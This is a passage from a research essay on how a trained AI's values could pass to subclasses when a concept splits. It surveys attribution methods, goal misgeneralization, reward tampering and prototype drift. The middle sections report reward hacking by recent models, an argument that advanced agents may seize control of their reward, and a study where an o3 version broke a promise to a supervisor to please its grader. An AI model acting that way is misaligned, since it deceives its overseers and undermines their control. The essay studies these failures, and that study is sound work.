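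Bailey and her colleagues measured the cosine similarity of 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", to 38 words for women and 36 for men. Cosine similarity is 1 for words that always appear in the same contexts. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to those for women by an average of 0.017, or a little under half a standard deviation. The differences were smaller but in the same direction for 538 words that describe personality and 252 verbs for things people do. The results were similar when they used another type of embedding or a collection of biomedical texts, and when they left out words like "he" that writers sometimes use for people in general.

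The number of cases doesn't explain the result, since about half of all people are women and words for men were not significantly more common in the text than words for women. A prototype test based on these embeddings would still make men the heir of "person", despite the small lead, and the version that sets the value of the other subclasses to zero would then give women no value. Nobody should accept that, because the embeddings reflect how people write about men and women, which has no bearing on what either group is worth.

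A defender could object that "person" never split into men and women, since people have always known the difference. That is true of people, but a machine could form a general concept of a person and only later learn to divide it, and its typicality scores could be just as skewed. The defender could also point out that "person" refers to women as much as to men, so the premise linking value to reference gives the right answer here and only the typicality test goes wrong. But tests based on reference can also go wrong about people. People first applied the word only to humans, so an intelligent alien would score zero on the sample test, however much it could suffer.

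Research on language models suggests that the gender of the default person depends on the model and the task. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt did not state. The animal was masculine in 40.6 per cent of the 23,800 stories they collected and feminine in 2.2 per cent. In most of the others, the models used "it" or repeated the animal's name. When 1,327 people completed almost the same story, 39.9 per cent made the animal masculine and 13.4 per cent made it feminine.

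But *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that women were overrepresented in stories by ten models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models the answers to personality tests and asked them to invent people to match. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented more women than men, while about 78 per cent of the characters from the larger of two Llama models were male, as were all of those from the smaller.

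The models agreed more about race, and all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented mostly white people. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), models' answers when the people involved were not described were most like their answers for people who were white, middle-aged, able-bodied and native-born. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models label text in place of human annotators. On average, models without further training to follow instructions matched White annotators' labels more closely than Black annotators' labels by 0.089. The gap was 0.047 for models with that training. The corresponding gaps between men and women were below 0.01.

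A similar bias may affect concepts that have nothing to do with people. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) found that more abstract words and phrases had more masculine associations in all 12 models tested. The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was only −0.17. But the heir rule's result can depend on very small differences, and many things people value, such as justice and knowledge, are abstract.

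### The expected cost of excluding a subclass

An agent that is unsure whether value follows reference can calculate what it risks by choosing a single heir. Suppose subclasses A and B have 100 items each, and every item that matters is worth 1. The agent has a credence of 0.7 that only A matters and 0.3 that both do. The expected worth of what it keeps is

- 0.7·100 + 0.3·200 = 130 if it keeps both subclasses;
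- 100 if it keeps only A.

Dropping B therefore loses 30 items' worth of value in expectation, so protecting B is worthwhile whenever it means giving up less than 0.3 of an item's worth per item. If it meant giving up 0.1 per item, for example, the agent would give up 10 items' worth to save an expected 30. Under the version of the heir rule that gives B no value, the agent would give up nothing to protect it.

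Strict refactoring makes the opposite mistake. It would give up as much as 1 per item, so at 0.6 per item it would give up 60 to save 30.

The agent could have a credence of 0.3 that B matters even if it were certain about reference. Suppose it is certain that its old concept referred only to A, but has a credence of 0.6 that value follows reference. If value doesn't follow reference, it thinks there is a 0.75 chance that B matters too. Its credence that B matters is then 0.4·0.75 = 0.3. Better evidence about reference couldn't reduce this credence, though the agent could still learn more about why it had valued A.

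It is also worth keeping B for a while if the agent can learn more, even when permanent protection isn't worthwhile. Suppose permanent protection means giving up 0.5 per item, which is more than the expected gain of 0.3, but the agent can first find out whether B matters. There is a 0.3 chance that it will find that B matters and then gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per item by protecting it. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.3·0.5 = 0.15 per item to preserve B until it knows. This supports the cautious version of the heir rule.

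These calculations assume that the agent can compare the worth of items under different hypotheses. That is easy here, because A is worth the same under both. But if the agent had a credence of only 0.03 that each B item was worth 10, the expected loss would again be 0.3 per item, so a far-fetched hypothesis about B could have as much influence as a plausible one. The agent would need to limit the weight it gives to unlikely hypotheses with very high stakes.

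### When a single heir is the right choice

Sometimes an agent can't protect all of both subclasses. Suppose there are 100 items of A, each certain to be worth 1, and each item of B has an expected worth of 0.3. If every item takes the same resources to protect and the agent has enough for 100, it should protect only A, as the heir rule recommends. If it has enough for 150, it should also protect 50 items of B, whereas the heir rule would leave the remaining resources unused.

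It is also right for only one subclass to inherit the value when the agent knows that the other lacks the feature the agent cared about. If a patient learns that half the tablets in a bottle are chalk, their credence that the chalk ones matter should be close to zero. The patient can conclude this without knowing which tablets were more common or what "my tablets" referred to.

In other cases, the value belongs to one particular thing because of its history. Suppose a student borrows a book from a classmate and later discovers that the classmate has an identical twin, whom the student has often mistaken for her. Even if the student now knows the twin better, and the two are equally good examples of a classmate, the book should go back to the one who lent it. Causal history gives the right answer here because it is also the reason for returning the book.

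## Finding the dominant cause of a trained value

Causal history can settle who should get a borrowed book back, but it is harder to apply to the values of a trained AI system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that depends on how well it does. An algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rewarded actions more likely. If the system later discovers that its rewards came from two kinds of thing, a causal version of the heir rule would assign the value to whichever kind was the dominant cause of what the system learned.

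"Dominant cause" could mean any of the following:

- the subclass with the most rewarded examples;
- the subclass whose removal from training would change the learned behaviour most;
- the link in the causal chain from the object to the recorded reward that best predicts the reward.

Evans gave no method for measuring dominance, but engineers can at least try to measure each of these.

### Counting rewarded examples

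The count is the easiest to obtain, but relying on it can favour a subclass that matters little. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Correct labels shape a classifier much as rewards shape an agent, although a classifier has no goals. The label "pneumothorax", meaning a collapsed lung, covered patients with and without a chest drain, which doctors insert to let out trapped air. In the test set, 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

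The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. When it classified an image as showing a collapsed lung, it was right 90 per cent of the time for patients with drains and 60 per cent of the time for those without.

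If the concept of a collapsed lung split into treated and untreated cases, choosing by count would let the treated cases keep the value. But an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital system that gave untreated cases no value would stop looking for the patients who most need help.

In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), the classifier was consistently more confident that a patient had a collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. This supports the explanation that such classifiers use the drain itself as a sign of disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in newer systems that process both images and text, whose average scores can conceal failures on an entire diagnosis.

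The count also doesn't reliably show which subclass a system learned best. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained another classifier to separate normal from abnormal limb X-rays. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, which made up 11 per cent of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 per cent. The AUC for joint disease was probably lower because the disease is subtle and the original labels had missed 40 per cent of it.

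### Estimating the effect of removal

To find the dominant cause in the second sense, engineers could train the system once on all the data, then once more for each subclass with that subclass left out, and see which omission changes its behaviour most. This takes a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, checking causes by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

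Training-data attribution tries to predict the result without retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the approach, which an engineer could apply to subclasses as follows:

1. Choose a number f that measures the behaviour, such as the model's error on a test question.
2. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ. The weight is 1 in the actual training run, and setting it to 0 removes the example.
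3. Calculate the slope gᵢ = ∂f/∂wᵢ, which is how quickly f changes as the example's weight changes slightly. The list of these slopes is the influence function.
4. Add up the slopes for all the examples in a subclass C. The predicted change in f from removing C is −Σ gᵢ.
5. Compare the sizes of the predicted changes. The subclass with the largest is the dominant cause.

The third step is the hard one. The classic method assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest average error. Then

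gᵢ = −(1/n)·∇f·H⁻¹·∇Lᵢ,

where n is the number of examples, ∇Lᵢ describes how the error on example i changes with the parameters, ∇f does the same for the measured behaviour, and H is the curvature of the average error. An example has a large influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that matters for f and in which the average error rises slowly, so that little holds them in place.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate the assumption because engineers rarely train them all the way to a minimum. H is also too large to invert, so practical methods approximate it.

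Influence functions can also misjudge the effect of removing a whole subclass, even when the assumption holds. Suppose a model learns the average of ten numbers. Eight come from subclass A and equal 0, and two come from subclass B and equal 10, so the model learns 2. Removing A would change the average by 8, and removing B would change it by −2. But the influence function predicts changes of 1.6 and −1.6, which are the same size.

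The tie occurs because the pushes from all the examples cancel out at the minimum of the average error. If two subclasses make up the whole training set, their predicted effects are therefore always equal and opposite, and neither can be dominant. The method approximates a curve with a straight line, which works for removing a few examples but not for removing most of the data.

### How reliable attribution is

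MAGIC calculates the slopes exactly by working backwards through every training step, instead of using the classic formula. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, during further training on instructions. They removed random sets of 1 per cent of the examples, retrained the model each time, and compared its actual errors with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.97, while two older methods did no better than chance. Removing 20 per cent of the examples made the predictions worse, and many subclasses are at least that large.

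Calculating the slopes for one test question takes three to five times as much compute as the training. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on MAGIC, points out that a single set of slopes gives predictions for every subset of the data. An agent could therefore compare many subclasses with little extra compute.

MAGIC also holds fixed the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that the same data can produce different models when those choices vary. Some examples greatly change the range of possible outcomes without necessarily changing the average. So the dominant cause of a value in one system may differ from the dominant cause across repeated training runs.

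Methods that need less computation depend heavily on technical details. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that existing formulas were based on a simpler training algorithm than the one most engineers use. They corrected the formula and compared its ranking of examples with the true ranking from retraining. The learning rate in the table is the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

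| Model and learning rate | Correlation with the old formula | Correlation with the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, highest rate tested | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, lowest rate tested | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, highest rate tested | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, lowest rate tested | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether the examples with the highest scores are related to the behaviour in question. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, then looked at questions that only the model with the full data got right. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential examples contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30 per cent for reflexive words such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35 per cent with one collection of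 texts and 26 per cent with Wikipedia. Earlier work that they cite found a similar problem in larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

Some of the apparent errors may be real causes. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The models' accuracy on facts was about 20 per cent, and removing the supporting sentences lowered it by less than four percentage points, so the models learned much of what they knew from other text. In the same way, a system might learn to value honesty partly from examples that aren't about honesty. The main cause of the value could then lie outside all the subclasses of "honesty".

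*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. A company that wanted its system to value one subclass could likewise pick the method that favors that subclass.

### Learners that produce their own data

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because what a system learns affects what it does next, and so which examples it is trained on. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) deals with this by attributing changes only within a single round of training. Rege (2026) explains in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that, over longer periods, removing an example can mean two things. One can keep the later examples and ask what the system would have learned from them, or let the changed system collect new ones.

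Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward the first time it crosses a bridge, and crosses it a thousand more times because of that reward. If engineers remove the first crossing but keep the rest, almost nothing changes. If they let the robot start again without learning from that crossing, it might never use the bridge again. The first crossing is therefore a minor cause by the first test but the dominant cause by the second. Rege proves that information about the effect measured by the first test is not enough in general to work out the effect measured by the second, and gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs.

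Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate effects over several rounds. On two simulated robots, their scores had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22 with the real effect of removing data, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method. In a moon-landing game, they also found examples that seemed harmful over a short period but helped the agent in the long run. If an agent used these scores to choose which subclass keeps a value, its choice could depend on the period over which it measured them.

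### Causes that always occur together

No method of removing examples can separate two features that are present in every rewarded example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows the consequences in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

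The old goal, a coin at the end of a level, has split into coins and ends of levels. Both have the same rewarded examples, so we can't choose between them by counting or removing examples. If we choose the feature that came to control the agent's behaviour, the end of the level keeps the value. That is the wrong choice, because the designers gave the reward for the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent used an algorithm designed for concept extrapolation to keep learning in the new levels without reward information. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

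More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These changes work by adding cases in which one feature appears without the other, but an agent that discovers a split after training can't go back and add such cases.

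Different features may control different parts of the same agent. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor continued through it on all 114 occasions. The wall would therefore inherit the value if we went by the critic's behaviour, but movement to the right would inherit it if we went by the actor's.

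In a maze experiment, an agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so the agent's preference for colour came from how it learned, not from how often each feature had been rewarded.

With current language models, the cause may come from an earlier stage of training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that solved every puzzle in which it needed a key to open a door. But objects that looked like goals also influenced the agent when they had no use in the task. The study suggests that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, searching only the task's rewards would miss the cause.

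### From the object to the recorded reward

The third meaning of "dominant cause" compares successive links in one causal chain, rather than different objects or features as before. Suppose engineers reward a robot for making diamonds. A diamond affects a camera image, the image affects a grader's approval, and the approval affects the number a computer records as the reward. Choosing among these links resembles the qua problem, except that the candidates form a causal chain instead of being kinds that share a sample.

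Imagine that the image correctly shows whether there is a diamond 95 per cent of the time, the grader judges the image correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the computer records the judgment correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each link matches the recorded reward this often:

| Link | Agreement with the recorded reward |
|---|---|
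| There is a diamond | 85.3% |
| The image shows a diamond | 89.2% |
| The grader approves | 99% |
| The computer records a reward | 100% |

The order doesn't depend on these numbers. Let I(X; R) be the mutual information between X and the recorded reward R, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about R. If each link affects R only through the next one, then

I(diamond; R) ≤ I(image; R) ≤ I(approval; R) ≤ I(R; R).

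Better cameras and graders can make a diamond's existence predict reward as well as the recorded reward does, but no better. A test that selects the best predictor of reward will therefore select the recorded reward or, at best, produce a tie. If the robot's concept of success split into "a diamond exists" and "the computer records a reward", the second would be the heir. Under the version of the heir rule that gives the other subclass no value, the robot would give up any number of diamonds to increase the recorded reward.

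Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent might reach this conclusion by itself. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may infer that they were satisfied by sending the reward. The engineers could provide evidence against the hypothesis that images are what matters by showing the robot a fake diamond and withholding the reward. But no observation can refute the hypothesis that reward is what matters, because the recorded reward always matches itself. An agent that accepted this hypothesis would have a reason to take control of how it receives rewards.

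### Does a system value its reward?

This argument assumes that an agent looks for the best explanation of its rewards and then pursues whatever that explanation identifies. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. The essay is about methods that directly adjust the probability of actions, including the one used in the CoinRun experiments.

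On Turner's view, reward causes a value without becoming the thing valued. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's internal processes are responding to rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those processes. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but no earlier reward has strengthened a tendency to seek the button. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would collect less rubbish if it came to care about the button.

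This is a good reply to the claim that every trained agent must value reward, but it doesn't help us find the right subclass using the heir rule. Turner also argues that selecting systems for high reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that reach the goal. So we can't identify a single dominant cause from selection pressure. Which feature the system comes to value depends on what it already represents and what is easy for it to learn.

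The reply is also weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, which could then strengthen thoughts about either from the start. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he had not analysed how this earlier training affects the argument.

Recent models exploit their graders by reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites tests by the evaluator METR in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original instructions and 95 per cent when the instructions asked for methods the designer probably intended. The report also describes a feedback loop that made several OpenAI models fixate on creatures. Neither case shows that a model wanted the recorded score, since a model that cheats on a test may only have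 learned that cheating completes the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate these possibilities by changing what models believed about their grader. In one task, a model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish its work. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when given documents stating that the grader rewarded completed tasks, and 9 per cent of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty. Its behaviour depended much more on what the grader would approve of than on either finishing the work or being honest. This is strong evidence that some trained models pursue a link near the end of the chain, although approval comes one link before the recorded reward.

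Designers can try to keep the last link from becoming the goal. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by changing the function to give higher rewards later. But the agent could still hold a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, which changes the function's input without changing the function.

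The robot's makers could also tell it to consider only objects in the world as heirs. That would exclude images, approval and recorded rewards, but it still might not identify what the makers want. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them, and show that even slightly confusing the two can cause severe misalignment. Langosco and colleagues observed an agent make a similar mistake. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but it had trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more than it could use. Keys and chests are both objects in the world, so the makers would still have to say which one they wanted for its own sake.

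## How stable the prototypes of learned systems are

Even if a robot's makers know they want diamonds and not recorded rewards, the robot has a neural network instead of a written definition of a diamond. The network turns each input into a long list of numbers called an internal vector. To apply a typicality test, someone has to find the robot's concept of a diamond among those vectors. Further training changes the vectors, so the test could select a different subclass after the next update.

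### Prototypes, directions and features

The usual prototype in a network is a class mean. If f(x) is the internal vector for input x, the prototype of class c is

μ_c = (1/n)·Σ f(x), summed over n examples of c.

A system can classify a new input by finding the nearest prototype.

Researchers also look for concept directions. One way to find one is to draw a line from the average vector of things outside a category to the average vector of its members. An input scores higher the further along that line it lies.

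A third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's vectors by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and researchers try to work out what it represents from the inputs that activate it.

These methods can select different subclasses, because the most extreme subclass scores highest on a direction, while the class mean tends to lie nearest a common or middling one. Suppose a network's direction for "spicy dish" starts at the average bland dish. Of the spicy dishes, 70 per cent are mild curries, which lie 3 units along the direction, and the rest are vindaloos, which lie 6 units along it. The class mean is at 3.9, closer to the mild curries, but vindaloos score highest on the direction and would probably also activate a "spicy" feature most strongly.

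### Agreement with human categories

Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 open language models with human ratings from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered each model's vectors for the items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 with vectors from the input layer, which represent words without context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

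The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's input-layer vector was to the vector for the category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

People also disagree about typicality, so these figures should be compared with a single person's. If two people's ratings correlate at r on average, one person's ratings should correlate with the average of a large group at about √r. The Sicilian students' average correlation of .37 gives about .61, and the .24 implied by Rosch's data gives about .49. Most models therefore match the average human ratings much less closely than a single student would.

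The layers that separated the categories best matched human typicality rankings less well than the input layer did. A designer who chose a layer for its clear categories would therefore get a less human ranking of their members. However, the experiment used the category's name as the prototype. A network could place robins close to the average bird without placing the word "robin" close to the word "bird", so the low correlations don't show that class means would do equally badly.

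### Concepts that prompts bring out

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained better results by prompting models to form a concept. They gave each model some descriptions paired with the matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for the moon. They then studied the vector from which the model predicted the missing word.

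With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B named the right word 89 per cent of the time. Assigning each concept to the category with the nearest prototype gave the human category 90.6 per cent of the time. Comparing concepts with individual stored members worked about as well, so the result doesn't favour prototype theory over exemplar theory. The vectors also predicted human ratings on scales such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature.

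The match was weaker for judgments that depend on appearance. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the vectors predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no method could do better than about 68 per cent. The vectors did worst when people had chosen mainly by colour or texture.

Xu and colleagues also caution that models do not necessarily use these vectors when they produce ordinary text. A system could therefore have human-like prototypes that have little effect on its behavior. If a designer used vectors from a special prompt to choose which subclass keeps the value, the system might still act on a different ranking of the subclasses.

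### Subclasses of everyday concepts

When an everyday concept splits, the heir rule has to rank its subclasses, such as breeds of dog. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, then gave eight models the same task. They calculated each type's availability, which is higher when more people name it and when they name it earlier.

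The type most available to a model was also the most available to people for 8 to 25 per cent of the concepts, depending on the model. Within the human data, the type that the most people named was the most available one for only 77 per cent of the concepts, so these two measures of centrality would give different heirs for the other 23 per cent.

Pedrotti and colleagues then made the task easier. They took the most and the least available type in each category and checked which one a model assigned a higher probability in a sentence such as "A shot glass is a type of glass". Guessing would be right half the time.

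| Types that people listed | Llama 3.1 70B | Average of all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73% | 59% |
| 6 to 10 | 68% | 61% |
| More than 10 | 61% | 49% |

For concepts with many types, the average model did no better than guessing, even though the task was only to distinguish the top of the list from the bottom. Applying the heir rule would often mean choosing between two types near the top.

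Asking a model directly for typicality ratings may work better. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated at .60 to .64 with human ratings, about what the formula above predicts for one more student. A model's ratings can therefore match human typicality fairly well even if its internal vectors don't. A designer who wanted a human ranking could ask a model for one, but it would describe human opinion, not the system's own concept.

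None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026. Shani and colleagues could not include closed models because the method needs access to their vectors. Researchers could still ask closed models for typicality ratings. But a system that chose an heir by answering a question would have to give the same answer however the question was worded.

### How far vectors move

Prototype drift is the distance between a class's mean vector before and after an update. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, write it as

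δ_c = ‖μ_c(new) − μ_c(old)‖,

where both means use the same examples and only the network has changed. They study image classifiers that learn new classes in stages and may not keep the old images. Such a system stores each class's mean and continues to use it after the network has changed. The stored means become out of date, and the system increasingly mistakes old classes for recent ones.

Vectors also move during a model's original training. Shani and colleagues examined 57 saved versions of the language model OLMo-7B. Its categories took shape within the first 100,000 training steps. Over the next 400,000 steps, the layer that best matched human categories shifted from the 29th to the 23rd, while the match improved slightly. Measuring prototypes at a fixed layer would have shown a large change, even though the model's categories were much the same.

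Several papers measure how far the vectors of individual inputs move during later training. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the old and new vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two versions of the language model Qwen3.8 in seven rounds. One stored what it learned in a single small set of added parameters, and the other used a memory indexed by short sequences of text. *COMET* (2026) tested a way to limit drift in a model that handles images and text. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) with a form in which the model also learns from its own earlier outputs.

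| Inputs | Similarity with the baseline method | Similarity with the method that drifts less |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, mathematics prompts | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8, coding prompts | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Image–text model, two photo collections | 0.78 and 0.76 | 0.88 and 0.86 |
| Language model, names of things not in the new data | 0.89 | 0.95 |

*COMET* reduced drift the most on the two photo collections. The table also describes individual inputs, not class means. A class mean moves at most as far as its members do on average, and it moves less if they move in different directions. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures means in language models, but it averages all the prompts in a dataset instead of the members of a concept. Its training method usually kept Qwen2.5-7B's averages closer to their original positions than standard fine-tuning did.

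Large drift isn't always harmful. In the Qwen3.8 experiment with added parameters, the vectors for mathematics moved much further than those for code, but the model's error on mathematics fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while its error on code rose from 0.20 to 0.28. A designer can't tell from the size of the drift alone whether a concept has been damaged, or whether a different subclass should now keep its value.

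### When drift changes the heir

Some changes move every vector without affecting which subclass is the most central. Suppose an update rotates all the vectors by the same rotation R, stretches them by the same factor a, and shifts them by the same vector b:

f_new(x) = a·R·f_old(x) + b.

Then the distance between any two inputs is a times what it was before. If the designer recalculates the prototype after the update, the nearest subclass stays the nearest, however large the drift. This does not hold for cosine similarity, because adding the same vector to everything changes the angles.

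When a concept splits into only two subclasses, the prototype test always selects the larger one. Training can move the subclasses anywhere, even unevenly, without changing which one keeps the value, as long as their means differ and their proportions stay the same.

With three subclasses, the heir can change. In the earlier worked example, A had 500 cases at position 0, B had 300 at position 4, and C had 200 at position 10, so B was closest to the mean. Suppose further training teaches the network a new feature that only B has and moves B a distance y in a new direction. The squared distances from the mean are then

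- 0.64 + 0.49y² for B;
- 10.24 + 0.09y² for A.

A inherits the value once y exceeds about 4.9. The cases and people's views of them haven't changed, but the network has learned something that makes B stand out.

A stored prototype is less stable, because even a uniform shift can change which subclass keeps the value. Suppose 60 per cent of a concept's members are at 0 and 40 per cent are at 10. The mean is 4, which is closer to 0, so the larger subclass keeps the value. An update then moves every member down by 3, which puts the subclasses at −3 and 7 and the correct mean at 1. But the stored prototype is still at 4, which is closer to 7, so the smaller subclass keeps the value instead.

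A simple inequality shows how accurate the prototype has to be. If the nearest subclass is at a distance d₁ and the next nearest at d₂, an error of ε in the prototype's position cannot change the heir as long as

2ε < d₂ − d₁.

Close contests therefore need very accurate prototypes.

### Compensating for drift

A system that hasn't kept its old examples can estimate where their mean has moved to. The usual method is to watch how the new examples move:

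1. Keep a copy of the old network before training on the new data.
2. After training, run the new data through both networks, which gives a pair of vectors for each example.
3. Find a map A that turns the old vectors into the new ones as accurately as possible, by minimising the sum of ‖A(f_old(x)) − f_new(x)‖².
4. Apply A to the stored prototypes.

Xu and Krawczyk compared methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network learned the classes in 10 or 20 rounds and then had to recognise all of them.

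| Method | Accuracy after 10 rounds | Accuracy after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages change but moves no prototypes (LwF) | 31.9% | 17.6% |
| Moves prototypes using the shifts of new examples (SDC) | 40.6% | 32.3% |
| Learns a map after each round (LDC) | 45.4% | 35.5% |
| Learns maps in both directions during training (BiCyc) | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The methods differ in other ways too, so compensation may not explain all of the improvement. Compensation also leaves considerable errors. Even with the best method in the table, accuracy on older classes fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points over the 10 rounds.

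Correcting for drift can also show what kind of drift occurred. If every vector had moved by the same amount in the same direction, subtracting a single vector would undo the change. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Query Drift Compensation*, using a model that finds documents by comparing their vectors with the vector of a search query. After training on five datasets in turn, the model had an average score of 49.4, compared with 54.1 for a model trained on all five at once. Subtracting the average drift from each query raised the score to 53.5, which closed 87 per cent of the gap. Using 20 vectors for different regions of the space, instead of one, added at most 0.7 points on any dataset. Most of the drift that hurt this model's searches was therefore close to a uniform shift.

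The image classifiers drifted less evenly. When Xu and Krawczyk replaced their flexible map with a linear one, which can rotate, stretch and shift the space but not bend it, accuracy fell by 3.5 points over 10 rounds and 4.2 over 20. They conclude that the drift depended on the content of the images. But the flexible map also had more parameters, and they did not test a linear map of the same size.

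Pretraining may explain part of the contrast. The document model had already learned from a huge amount of text, while the image networks were trained from scratch. Xu and Krawczyk say that engineers usually update pretrained networks slowly, which limits drift, and their method gained little when they used a pretrained network to classify birds. But Qwen3.8 was also pretrained, and its vectors for mathematics still moved a long way.

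### Changes hidden by a common component

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* found a drift of about 5 per cent in every version of its experiment and attributed it to learning the format of the task. This part of the drift was unrelated to forgetting. A change of format probably affects most inputs in a similar way, so it may also be harmless to the heir.

A component shared by all of a network's vectors can also make the network look more stable than it is. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied ways of adapting a language model by changing what comes before the user's text. In prompt tuning, engineers train extra input vectors without changing the model itself. The adapted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the originals. After the researchers subtracted each version's average, the similarity fell to 0.47. For a related method, prefix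 tuning, it fell from 0.50 to 0.16.

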